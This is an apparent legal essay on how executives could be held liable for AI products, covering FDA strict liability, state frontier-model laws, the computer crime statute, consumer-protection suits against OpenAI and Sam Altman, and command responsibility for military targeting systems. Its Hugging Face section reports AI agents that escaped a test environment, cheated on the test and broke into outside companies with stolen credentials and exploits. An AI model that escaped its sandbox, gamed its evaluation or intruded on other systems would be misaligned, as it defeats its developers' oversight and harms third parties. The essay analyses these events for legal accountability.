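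Suppose a company has clearance for a program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its engineers retrain the model, and the new version finds more cases overall but misses more on images from older machines. A product manager wrongly treats the retraining as a routine update. The company sends the new version to hospitals in several states without notifying the FDA, and the chief executive never hears about the change.

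The company has committed an offence, because a device is misbranded if its maker skipped a required notification. *Strict liability in the age of AI*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, quotes the Act's ban on shipping misbranded devices across state lines and notes that prosecutors don't have to prove intent. They also don't have to prove that a patient was hurt.

Prosecutors would then have to connect the chief executive to the failure to stop the release. They would look for evidence that the chief executive could have stopped or promptly withdrawn it, such as a rule that senior management approves new versions, or an organisation chart on which the regulatory staff report to the chief executive. Such evidence would be easy to find at a small company. The chief executive could claim to have been powerless, but could have required regulatory staff to sign off on every retrained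 model, much as Park could have changed how Acme kept its warehouses clean.

The offence is shipping a version that lacked clearance, and the company decides what it ships. The unpredictability of modern models, which makes many other charges difficult, therefore does not help this defendant.

The chief executive would have a better defence if the FDA had cleared the version in use and the only problem was an error on the label. Suppose the label claimed, based on a careful trial, that the device caught 95 per cent of collapsed lungs, but the figure was badly wrong for a group of patients whom nobody had thought to test separately. A false label also makes a device misbranded, so the company may still be guilty. If *Park* requires negligence, as Judge Gruender argued in *DeCoster*, the chief executive is probably not guilty. If officers are excused only when they could not have prevented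 the violation, prosecutors could argue that a larger trial would have exposed the error.

### Companies that use AI to make food and drugs

A company can break the Act with an AI system that it merely uses. For example, a food manufacturer might replace some of its inspectors with cameras and a model that detects contamination. If the model misses contamination in a batch and the manufacturer ships it, the food is adulterated, just as it would be if a human inspector had missed it.

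Hogan Lovells suggests that *DeCoster* could be a roadmap for convicting executives who knew nothing of what an AI system had produced. It is right that executives can be convicted without such knowledge, but it leaves out that both judges in the majority found the DeCosters negligent. In an AI case, negligence would depend on what the executive had done to check the system. Hogan Lovells advises companies to review training data, test outputs and keep people monitoring the system. An executive who had insisted on those precautions would have a much stronger defence than one who had replaced inspectors with cameras.

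The article says the risk of prosecution is more than hypothetical, but it names no executive charged over an AI product. Its main evidence is a February 2024 speech in which Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, promised to seek stiffer sentences when misuse of AI made an offence more dangerous. The 2025 executive order has since moved federal policy away from strict liability.

In both settings, the executive at risk runs the company that sells the device or the food. The executives of the laboratory that built the underlying model are much further from the offence. Whether a general-purpose chatbot is a medical device depends on the use its seller intends, not on whether people ask it about their symptoms, and advertising is evidence of that intent. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that the company's social media posts promoted ChatGPT as a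 way to manage one's healthcare. Florida uses the allegation to show deception. But if the FDA decided that such advertising promoted a chatbot for diagnosing disease, it could treat the chatbot as a device sold without clearance, and the officers who approved the campaign could face a charge under *Park*.

An AI executive could also be liable under the Clean Air Act, which explicitly covers responsible corporate officers, if their company knowingly ran gas turbines at a data centre without a required permit. This liability would not depend on how the company's AI models behave.

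### State laws on frontier models

Three states have passed safety laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. These laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so they are an obvious place to look for an offence.

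California's penalty clause applies to a "large frontier developer" that fails to publish or submit a required document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework, or that makes a prohibited false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the state attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The clause creates no crime and sets no penalty for officers.

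New York's attorney general can likewise seek civil penalties from a developer, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million. Illinois went further than the other two states on oversight. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. The Illinois law also places its duties on large developers and appears to follow the same civil model.

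A prosecutor therefore cannot use the California or New York law as the predicate offence for a *Park* charge. The argument that won *Dotterweich*, in which the majority read "any person" to include officers, would also be hard to repeat. California defines a large frontier developer as one whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million, and a chief executive, as an individual, cannot meet that definition.

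The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and the largest laboratories earn far more. Frankfurter's worry in *Dotterweich* about fines that work as a licence fee applies here too. The laws may still affect executives indirectly, because a published framework is a public promise about safety, which can become evidence in a consumer protection case if the company breaks it.

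### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and said it suspected an AI agent acting on its own. The following week, OpenAI announced that two of its most capable models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The models had got out of the company's internal test environment.

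Slabe (2026) reports in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that OpenAI was running the test with reduced safeguards, and that the agents were trying to cheat on it when they broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. In its own review, published on 26 August, OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

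Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic searched its records after the Hugging Face breach and found three intrusions it had missed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents.

Arguably, none of the new state laws required OpenAI to report the July incident, as Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded in a Lawfare analysis that Slabe cites. Of the three laws, only California's was in force, and most of its categories of reportable incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

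### Whose intent counts under the computer crime statute

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its simplest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information by doing so. Above the Law, a legal news site, calls the Act infamously broad, and what the agents did would fit it easily. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the agents reportedly used compromised credentials, exploited vulnerabilities and retrieved information from Hugging Face's systems. The firm thinks the Act would probably prohibit all of this if a person had done it.

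The word "intentionally" in the CFAA makes prosecution difficult. Just Security explains that most ordinary federal crimes require only that the defendant acted knowingly. The CFAA also said "knowingly" until 1986, when Congress changed the word to protect people who entered somebody else's system by mistake, according to a Senate report. Because the agents themselves cannot be defendants, prosecutors would have to find a person who meant to get into Hugging Face's computers without permission.

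The engineers who ran the test are closest to the event, and the fact that software did the breaking in would not protect them. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-spreading program that crashed computers across the early internet. He said he had not meant to cause damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the program to enter computers without authorisation. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he also intended the damage. A programmer can therefore commit this crime through software that runs without further instruction. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's machines, whereas OpenAI says its staff were running an internal test that the models escaped.

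Anthropic's incidents are a slightly harder case. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that they happened during cybersecurity evaluations, so the staff presumably did want the models to break into something. But Anthropic said the test environments were open to the internet "due to a misunderstanding", and an engineer who believes the target is a practice system does not intend to enter a real company's network.

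The company is also hard to convict if no employee is guilty. Courts have sometimes combined several employees' knowledge, but that does not create an intention that none of them had. Mihailis Diamantis, a legal scholar, has proposed treating an AI system's conduct as the company's own and inferring the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour. Slabe thinks such a pattern could be difficult to prove, and courts or Congress would first have to adopt the proposal.

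The chief executive is even further from liability. The CFAA expressly requires intent, and some of its felonies carry five or ten years in prison, so applying *Park* to it would greatly extend the doctrine. Even under the hazardous waste law, the First Circuit refused to accept an officer's position as a substitute for proof of knowledge.

Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, and Cohen and colleagues treat a company's liability for an autonomous agent as an open question. Slabe is more definite, arguing that "no criminal offense squarely fits" the intrusion and that the law could not reach the conduct. He is probably right about the events in July, given what the companies and investigators have published. But his second claim is too broad, because the CFAA would apply to an employee who saw the agents inside Hugging Face's systems and deliberately let them continue. Nobody has published evidence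 that this happened, though a full criminal investigation would look for it.

Later incidents may also be easier to prosecute than the first. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) describes reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour, most of which caused no known harm outside the company. An executive who has read about these incidents and approves another test with the same weaknesses can hardly claim that a break-in was unforeseeable. But awareness of a risk is only recklessness, which is enough under the CFAA for the resulting damage but not for the break-in itself, which must be intentional. Prosecutors would need to show that the executive was practically certain the agents would enter outside systems, and a court might still require proof that the executive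 wanted them to.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a similar gap in British law. The Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, long before anyone had to consider autonomous agents, and the firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be a crime. Several proposals would fill the gap, including Slabe's draft offence for companies that fail to prevent harm by their AI systems.

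Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they must show that the defendant violated it, which raises the problem of intent again. The Act doesn't allow claims for negligent design of software. Hugging Face could have tried an ordinary negligence claim, but it chose to work with OpenAI on repairing the damage, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

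### Executives and deceptive practices

Consumer protection law can also make officers liable, even when no crime has occurred. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Once the FTC proves that a company violated the ban, a court can also issue an order against any individual who took part in the practice or had the authority to control it. To make that individual repay consumers, the FTC must also show that they had some knowledge of the practice. In *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), a federal appeals court held that it is enough to show that the individual was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected fraud and deliberately avoided the facts.

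"Authority to control" is close to the test in *Park*, and a chief executive will often meet it. The consequences are much milder because the case is civil, without prison terms. The practice must also be unfair or deceptive, so selling a dangerous product is not automatically a violation. A company that calls the product safe while its own staff warn of the danger is in a much weaker position.

The FTC has already used this power against a technology executive over poor security. In 2023 it finalised an order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a breach exposed the data of about 2.5 million customers. The FTC said both had known of the security problems for two years before the breach. If Rellas runs another company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, the order requires him to set up a security programme there. An equivalent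 order against the head of an AI laboratory could require safety testing at every company that person later led.

States have similar statutes, which have become the main legal tool against AI companies. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) gives three reasons. The laws often set a penalty for each violation, so the total grows quickly for a product with millions of users. States frequently don't have to prove that particular people suffered losses. Defendants also find it hard to move the cases to federal court.

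### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Attorney General James Uthmeier called it the first lawsuit of its kind by a state, according to his office. The case is separate from the state's criminal investigation of OpenAI.

The complaint has ten counts. Four rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive conduct and the collection of young children's data without parental consent. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida names Altman in every count except fraudulent misrepresentation, which it brings against OpenAI alone.

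The state alleges that Altman "actively and personally participated" in the wrongful conduct and generally controlled, directed and approved it. This wording covers two tests that Florida courts might apply to individual defendants. Florida courts give great weight to federal decisions under the FTC Act, under which authority to control the conduct can substitute for direct participation. But in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), a Florida appeals court required an individual defendant to have participated directly. If judges follow that case strictly, the state will have to prove that Altman himself took part in the conduct.

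The complaint alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, and that he pushed out GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, without a sufficient safety review and despite warnings from OpenAI's own scientists. It also alleges that GPT-4o was involved in several of the worst cases it describes. These allegations are specific enough that internal emails and testimony could confirm or refute them, and they are the state's best argument for gross negligence.

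Evidence of a rushed release is weaker support for the deception count, because rushing a release is not in itself a false statement. Florida has to connect Altman to claims that were likely to mislead consumers. The complaint quotes him promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", but that concerns the model's ability more than its safety, and a court might dismiss it as sales talk. The product liability counts are also hard to apply to him, since product liability law mainly concerns the businesses that make and sell a product.

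If the state succeeds under the deceptive practices law, the court could impose penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is a negligence standard. The court would have to decide whether to count violations by advertisement, user or conversation. If it counted one violation for each of 10,000 users, the maximum would be $100 million.

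OpenAI denies responsibility for the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, one of the attacks behind the suit, and says it is cooperating with the criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The company also says it trains its models to be safe, as eWeek's *Florida Sues OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns* reports.

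The first dispute in court was over whether the case belonged in state or federal court. OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that it raised federal questions because the complaint relied on the federal children's privacy law. Florida replied that it had expressly disclaimed any federal claim and cited the privacy law only to show unfairness under state law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In the latest reported ruling, the federal court agreed that it had no jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 10 September 2026). The ruling did not decide whether Altman is liable.

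On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and bar misleading claims about safety. Uthmeier's motion relies heavily on the Hugging Face breach and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. It also uses the company's own calls for regulation against it: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." According to Walker and Lotz, OpenAI responded that it wants policies that apply to the entire industry rather than to one company.

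This is an ambitious use of a consumer protection case, because a ban on developing models is much further removed from the sale of ChatGPT to Floridians than a ban on misleading claims, which follows naturally from the complaint. The request matters for Altman personally because it names him as well as the company, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* notes. An injunction against OpenAI would already bind its officers once they had notice of it, but one against Altman by name could continue to bind him if he left. Anyone who defies an injunction can be jailed for contempt of court, so a civil case could eventually lead to an executive being jailed without any predicate offence.

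### The FTC's demands on AI companies

The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. It sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents on 14 October 2026, Curi reported for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The source also said the agency planned to make top executives testify. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

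States are using similar tools. Slabe notes that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under its consumer protection laws on 24 August, after 15 states jointly demanded records and tighter controls.

The FTC uses a demand of this kind to gather evidence, not to accuse anyone. But the combination of topics suggests a familiar kind of case, in which the agency compares what a company told the public about safety with what its staff knew. Testimony would help the FTC decide whether to name individuals, because the agency can question executives about who approved a release, who could have stopped it and who had read the incident reports. The answers bear directly on participation, authority and knowledge.

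Even so, the FTC probably poses less financial risk to an executive than Florida does. The agency generally cannot fine anyone for a first deceptive practice, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its most convenient way to get refunds for consumers. An individual is more likely to face a long-lasting order like the one against Rellas.

The investigation creates one serious criminal risk separate from *Park*. In 2016, while the FTC was investigating Uber's security, hackers stole data on millions of the company's users. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers and hid the theft from the agency. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation. An AI executive who hid a safety incident from the FTC during the current investigation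 could face the same obstruction charge, even if the incident was not a crime.

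## Command responsibility and civilian superiors

Consumer law and the RCO doctrine are of little use against an executive whose product helps a foreign army commit war crimes. Command responsibility, international law's own rule for superiors, also applies to civilians. A superior is liable if four things are true:

- The superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish it.
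- Those subordinates committed an international crime, or were about to.
- The superior knew of the crime, or had enough warning of it. How much warning is enough varies between courts.
- The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, punish it or report it to the authorities.

Command responsibility, like the rule in *Park*, punishes people who had power and did not use it. But it always requires some knowledge or fault, and the superior is convicted for murders or rapes that subordinates committed rather than for a regulatory misdemeanour.

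### From Yamashita to Čelebići

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's forces in the Philippines late in the Second World War, when his troops killed thousands of civilians and prisoners. Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* traces the modern doctrine of command responsibility to his trial before a US military commission in 1945. The commission sentenced him to death for failing to control his troops, and in *In re Yamashita* (1946) the U.S. Supreme Court refused, by six votes to two, to intervene. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that the law of war requires a commander to take the measures within his power to protect prisoners and civilians. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, as he had in *Dotterweich*, objecting that Yamashita was not charged with ordering the crimes or even knowing of them. He added that American attacks had wrecked the communications Yamashita needed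 to control his men.

It is still unclear what the military commission that tried Yamashita thought he knew. Trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal, the ICTY (1998), quoted a comment on the case by the United Nations War Crimes Commission. According to the comment, the crimes were so widespread that they could show either that Yamashita knew of them or that he had failed in a duty to find out. On the second explanation, a commander can be guilty through carelessness alone.

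Those judges were deciding the *Čelebići* case, about a prison camp in central Bosnia where Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces killed and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. They held that the test for liability is effective control, which can come from a formal appointment or from how an organisation works in practice. They rejected the defence's argument that only people with a military commander's authority to give binding orders could be liable. A civilian can also have effective control, but only if it is similar to a military commander's control over subordinates.

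The judges relied on trials from the 1940s to show that the doctrine covered civilians. The Tokyo tribunal had convicted Koki Hirota, Japan's foreign minister during the massacre at Nanking. He had accepted the War Ministry's assurances that the atrocities would stop, although reports of them kept arriving. A French military court had convicted directors of the Roechling ironworks for failing to stop the abuse of forced labourers at their plant. Some of the abusers belonged to the Gestapo, and nothing in the judgment indicated that the directors had any formal power over them.

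In 2001, the tribunal's appeals judges held that even substantial influence is not enough for command responsibility if the accused could not actually prevent or punish the crimes. IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence*, an entry in the case-law database of the tribunal's successor body, reproduces the key passage. The ruling greatly reduced the value of the Hirota and Roechling cases as precedents for prosecuting an AI executive, because Hirota and the Roechling directors had influence rather than command.

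The *Čelebići* verdicts show how strict this test is. According to the tribunal's summary, ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Zejnil Delalic, Zdravko Mucic* (1998), the trial judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, as a superior and sentenced him to seven years. They sentenced his deputy, Hazim Delić, to 20 years for crimes he had committed himself, but acquitted him as a superior because the prosecution had not proved that he had a superior's authority. They also acquitted Zejnil Delalić, whom prosecutors had described as the coordinator of local forces, because he had too little control over the camp and its guards. The appeals judges upheld that acquittal, according to ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Celebici case* (2001).

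### What a civilian must have known

The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda applied the same mental standard to military and civilian superiors. Superiors could be liable only if they knew or "had reason to know" of the crimes. Under *Čelebići*, superiors had reason to know if they had information that would alert them to the risk of crimes and the need to investigate. A superior who deliberately ignored such information could still be liable, but one who had none was not liable merely for failing to look for it.

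Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets different standards for military commanders and civilian superiors. A military commander is liable if he knew or, given the circumstances, "should have known" that his forces were committing crimes or about to do so. The "should have known" test is close to negligence. A civilian superior must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and the crimes must have concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control.

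Suppose staff in a war zone send weekly reports to headquarters, and several describe the killing of prisoners. A general who never opens the reports may be guilty, because a competent commander would have read them, but a chief executive who never opens them probably isn't, because it is hard to consciously disregard a report one has not read. The chief executive would be much more likely to be guilty if an assistant had summarised the reports aloud, or if he had stopped reading them because he suspected what they contained.

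The military standard also covers anyone "effectively acting as a military commander", such as a politician who runs a militia. The head of an AI company would normally fall under the civilian standard.

### Bemba and the remote commander

Jean-Pierre Bemba was a Congolese politician who was effectively a military commander. Troops from his armed movement entered the Central African Republic in October 2002, where they murdered, raped and pillaged over the next five months. ICC trial judges unanimously convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years (International Justice Monitor, 2018). In June 2018, the court's appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

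According to an ICC statement (2018), the majority found that the trial judges had convicted Bemba partly for acts outside the charges. It also found that they had made serious errors in concluding that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures against the remaining crimes. These errors included misjudging what he could do as a "remote commander sending troops to a foreign country", and whether he had tried to refer the allegations to the authorities there.

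The trial judges had criticized Bemba's inquiries into the crimes as too limited. *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) excerpts the majority's response that a commander who sets up an independent inquiry must not interfere with it, and is not to blame merely because others carried it out badly.

The two dissenting judges, Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański, would have upheld the conviction. They thought the majority had applied the wrong standard for reviewing a trial court's findings. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the majority set the bar quite low, although the treaty's requirement of "all necessary and reasonable measures" implies high expectations. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* criticizes the majority's reasoning about remoteness for leaving several issues unresolved.

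Bemba's acquittal is of limited help to distant superiors. The majority held that judges must consider what a superior could realistically have done from where he was, but not that distance deprives him of control. Distance also matters less for some software companies. Bemba had to investigate through people in another country, whereas a company that hosts its own model may have a log of every request. If the model runs on an army's isolated network, however, the company may see even less than Bemba could.

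### A tea factory and a radio station

Running a business is no defence in itself. The *Čelebići* judges cited Karl Mummenthey, who managed companies that used concentration camp labour and claimed at his trial to be a private businessman. The court that tried him rejected the claim because he was also an SS officer with military power of command. The Rwanda tribunal later convicted two business leaders whose power came mostly from running their organisations.

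Alfred Musema was director of the Gisovu Tea Factory, a state-owned business in western Rwanda. During the genocide of 1994 he led attacks on Tutsi refugees, and some of the attackers were his employees. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda sentenced him to life in prison in 2000, both for his own acts and as the employees' superior. The judges found that he had legal and financial control over the employees, above all through his power to appoint and dismiss them. They found that he could have dismissed those who joined the attacks, or threatened to, and tried to stop them from using the factory's vehicles and uniforms.

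Prosecutors also said Musema had authority over other people in the region, including villagers who grew tea for the factory. The judges accepted that local people saw him as powerful, but were not satisfied that he controlled anyone beyond his employees.

Ferdinand Nahimana was a founder of RTLM, a private radio company whose presenters urged listeners to kill Tutsi. In 2007 the tribunal's appeals judges upheld his conviction as the presenters' superior and set his sentence at 30 years. The presenters had committed the underlying crime, incitement to genocide, simply by speaking on air. Nahimana had once intervened to stop the station's attacks on the UN peacekeeping force, and the attacks had stopped. This was important evidence that he could have stopped other broadcasts too.

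The same judges overturned the corresponding finding against Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, another of the station's leaders, because prosecutors had not proved that he still controlled the staff once the genocide began. A board seat is therefore not enough to establish command responsibility without evidence of power over the staff at the time of the crimes.

These convictions are imperfect precedents for an ICC case against an AI executive. Musema took part in the killings himself, and the Rwanda tribunal used the "had reason to know" standard, which is easier to meet than the ICC's standard for civilians.

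### When the customer's soldiers commit the crime

Suppose an army buys a targeting system from an AI company, and its soldiers use the system to attack civilians. The company's chief executive reads credible reports of the attacks but continues the contract. The soldiers have committed a crime and the chief executive knows about it, so command responsibility depends on whether the executive had control over the soldiers.

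The trial judges in *Bemba* listed ten signs of effective control, which Spadaro (2023) reproduces in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, an article on autonomous weapons. The table applies six of these signs to the army's soldiers and to engineers the company might send to work alongside them.

| Sign of effective control | Over the customer's soldiers | Over the company's own engineers |
|---|---|---|
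| Power to give orders and have people follow them | No | Yes, within their job |
| Power to discipline, replace or remove people | No | Yes |
| Power to send people to the fighting or withdraw them | No | Yes, by ending the posting |
| Power to start investigations | Only into how the army used the product | Yes |
| Control over weapons and communications | Partial: one system among many | Partial: access to the company's system |
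| Control over finances | No | Yes, through their pay |

The supplier's partial control over weapons and communications is the only sign that clearly points towards liability for the soldiers' crimes. That control could be considerable if the company runs the system on its own servers, because staff could then monitor how the army uses it, update it remotely and switch it off.

Monitoring gives an executive knowledge, but not control. An update can change which targets the system recommends, but the soldiers still decide whether to fire. It is harder to say whether the power to switch the system off amounts to effective control, because the definition includes the ability to prevent crimes, and if the attacks depend on the system, the executive could prevent them by ending the service.

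That ability must, however, come from a relationship between a superior and subordinates. In *Halilović* (2007), the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges gave the example of a police officer who may be able to prevent and punish crimes in his area without being the criminals' superior. If the power to withhold something essential were enough, a company that supplied an army's fuel would count as the superior of that army's soldiers.

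Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, had great influence in central Bosnia and sometimes gave orders to Bosnian Croat forces. Trial judges still found that he was not the forces' superior, in a judgment quoted by the legal database Case Matrix Network. They convicted him on other grounds. A software supplier would be much further from commanding soldiers than Kordić was.

A power to switch off service would therefore not amount to effective control over the customer's soldiers, even combined with monitoring and updates. Suspending an officer's account is at most a weak form of discipline, because the officer keeps their rank, weapon and unit. There could be effective control if soldiers in practice took orders from the company's staff, who could have them removed for disobeying. Aiding and abetting is the more natural charge against an executive who merely leaves the system running,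 since the executive is better described as helping the army than as commanding it.

### When the company's own engineers commit it

The executive faces a much greater risk of liability if the company's employees take part in the crime. Suppose the company posts engineers to the army's headquarters to adjust the targeting system. One engineer learns that officers plan to bomb a working hospital and uses the system to help them choose when to attack.

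Spadaro explains that the underlying crime can include other forms of participation, such as aiding and abetting, so the engineer does not have to be the one who drops the bomb. But prosecutors must prove every element of the engineer's guilt. At the ICC, they would have to show that the engineer meant to facilitate the attack, or intentionally contributed to it knowing what the officers planned. If the engineer sincerely believed that the building was an arms depot, the engineer is probably not guilty, and the company's managers cannot be liable as superiors.

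Control would be fairly easy to prove because the managers, like Musema, can dismiss the engineer. According to IRMCT's *Superior responsibility*, judges may presume that formal authority brings effective control unless the evidence shows otherwise. An army officer may also direct the engineer's daily work, but this would not excuse the managers, because more than one superior can be liable for the same crime. Case Matrix Network quotes a judgment holding that other superiors' liability does not release the accused.

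The chief executive must also have known of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. A message from the engineer's manager describing the planned attack would probably be enough. A general warning about the army's poor human rights record would not be enough, because it does not clearly indicate that the company's own staff were taking part in crimes.

A chief executive who received that message would have to take reasonable measures, such as recalling the engineers, cutting off their access to the system and reporting the plan to authorities able to stop it. The Rwanda tribunal's appeals judges held in the *Bagosora* case that a crisis does not remove this duty, and that what a superior must do depends on the superior's degree of control (Case Matrix Network reproduces the passage). *Bemba* would support the defence of an executive who promptly commissioned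 an independent inquiry into an earlier attack, even if the inquiry achieved little. But the duties to prevent and to punish are separate, as Coco points out, so that inquiry would not be a defence to a charge of failing to prevent a later attack.

Employees who work on military AI as reservists are a different case, because their employer does not direct what they do in uniform. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) cites a technology executive, Avi Hasson, who said that reservists from Google, Meta and Microsoft had significantly advanced Israel's military AI. An employer could dismiss a reservist, but Article 28 makes civilian superiors liable only for crimes connected with activities under their own responsibility and control, so the employer's executives would have a strong defence.

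### Whether an AI system can be a subordinate

Michael Scharf and Isabelle Bazzy, of Case Western Reserve University's law school, want to extend command responsibility to cases where it is hard to find a guilty person. They are especially concerned about soldiers who approve an AI system's recommendations without really checking them. They propose that courts treat such systems as "digital subordinates" of the people who control them.

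The proposal adapts three traditional duties of commanders. Training a digital subordinate would mean designing, testing and updating the system so that it complies with the law of war. Preventing its violations would mean monitoring it in real time and being able to override it. Since nobody can meaningfully discipline software, the people responsible for it would be disciplined instead. A commander would be held to the military standard, which makes him liable if he should have known that the system would cause violations.

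Scharf and Bazzy use Israel's war in Gaza as their case study. They describe Gospel as a system that helps select buildings to bomb, and Lavender as one that scores Palestinians from 1 to 100 for their similarity to militants. They cite press reports that Lavender initially flagged as many as 37,000 men, with an error rate of up to ten per cent. If that rate applied to the whole list, up to 3,700 men were flagged wrongly. One source told reporters that the numbers kept changing because they depended on how strictly the army defined a Hamas operative. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and says the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence.

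The article also describes a strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. An experimental audio tool estimated his location from his intercepted calls. The military approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would have to destroy several apartment buildings to be sure of killing him. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians.

The Biari strike only weakly supports a new concept, because people authorised the attack despite receiving a warning. Prosecutors could investigate them and their superiors under existing law, regardless of which tool had found Biari. The concept would matter more if an operator honestly and reasonably relied on a Lavender score that turned out to be wrong. The operator would probably lack the intent required for a war crime, and without a crime by a subordinate, the operator's commander would not be liable either.

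Scharf and Bazzy would also extend liability well beyond the army. They argue that developers, procurement officers and operators are all de facto commanders, because their decisions about design, data and deployment shape which targets an army attacks. They give the example of a developer whose prejudices lead them to train a system on biased images.

Applying command responsibility to developers is the least convincing part of Scharf and Bazzy's proposal. A developer may influence whom soldiers attack, but usually cannot prevent or punish the soldiers' crimes, and the *Čelebići* appeal judgment held that influence is not enough. Scharf and Bazzy also rely on the "should have known" standard, which Article 28 reserves for military commanders and people acting as commanders. A developer who deliberately trained a system to mark civilians as fighters might be guilty of participating in the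 resulting attacks, even without being a commander.

Coco and Spadaro reject the idea of an AI subordinate because controlling a tool is different from controlling people. The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon, replace it, or limit where and when it operates, much as he can with troops. Spadaro replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon. A superior must also be able to punish subordinates or refer them for prosecution, which is impossible with a machine. Spadaro doubts that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon counts as punishment.

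The same objection applies to an AI company's control over its own model. This is the kind of control an owner has over equipment, and under current law it doesn't make the company's executives superiors of the model. That is true even though the company may be able to retrain the model, monitor everything it does and shut it down within minutes, which is more control than a general has over an army.

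Scholars also disagree about whether a machine's conduct can count as the underlying crime. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that it is enough for the machine to carry out the prohibited act, such as an attack on civilians. They point out that a superior may be liable even when a human subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have the mental state the crime requires.

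Coco and Spadaro have the better argument on current law. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no agency or intent, so it is unclear how a digital subordinate could commit the crime for which its commander would be liable. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and defendants would argue for the same caution over who counts as a subordinate. Coco mentions the alternative of treating a superior's failure to act as a separate offence of neglecting a duty. This offence could cover AI systems without anyone having to pretend that a machine had committed a crime, but he thinks it could require significant changes to the law.

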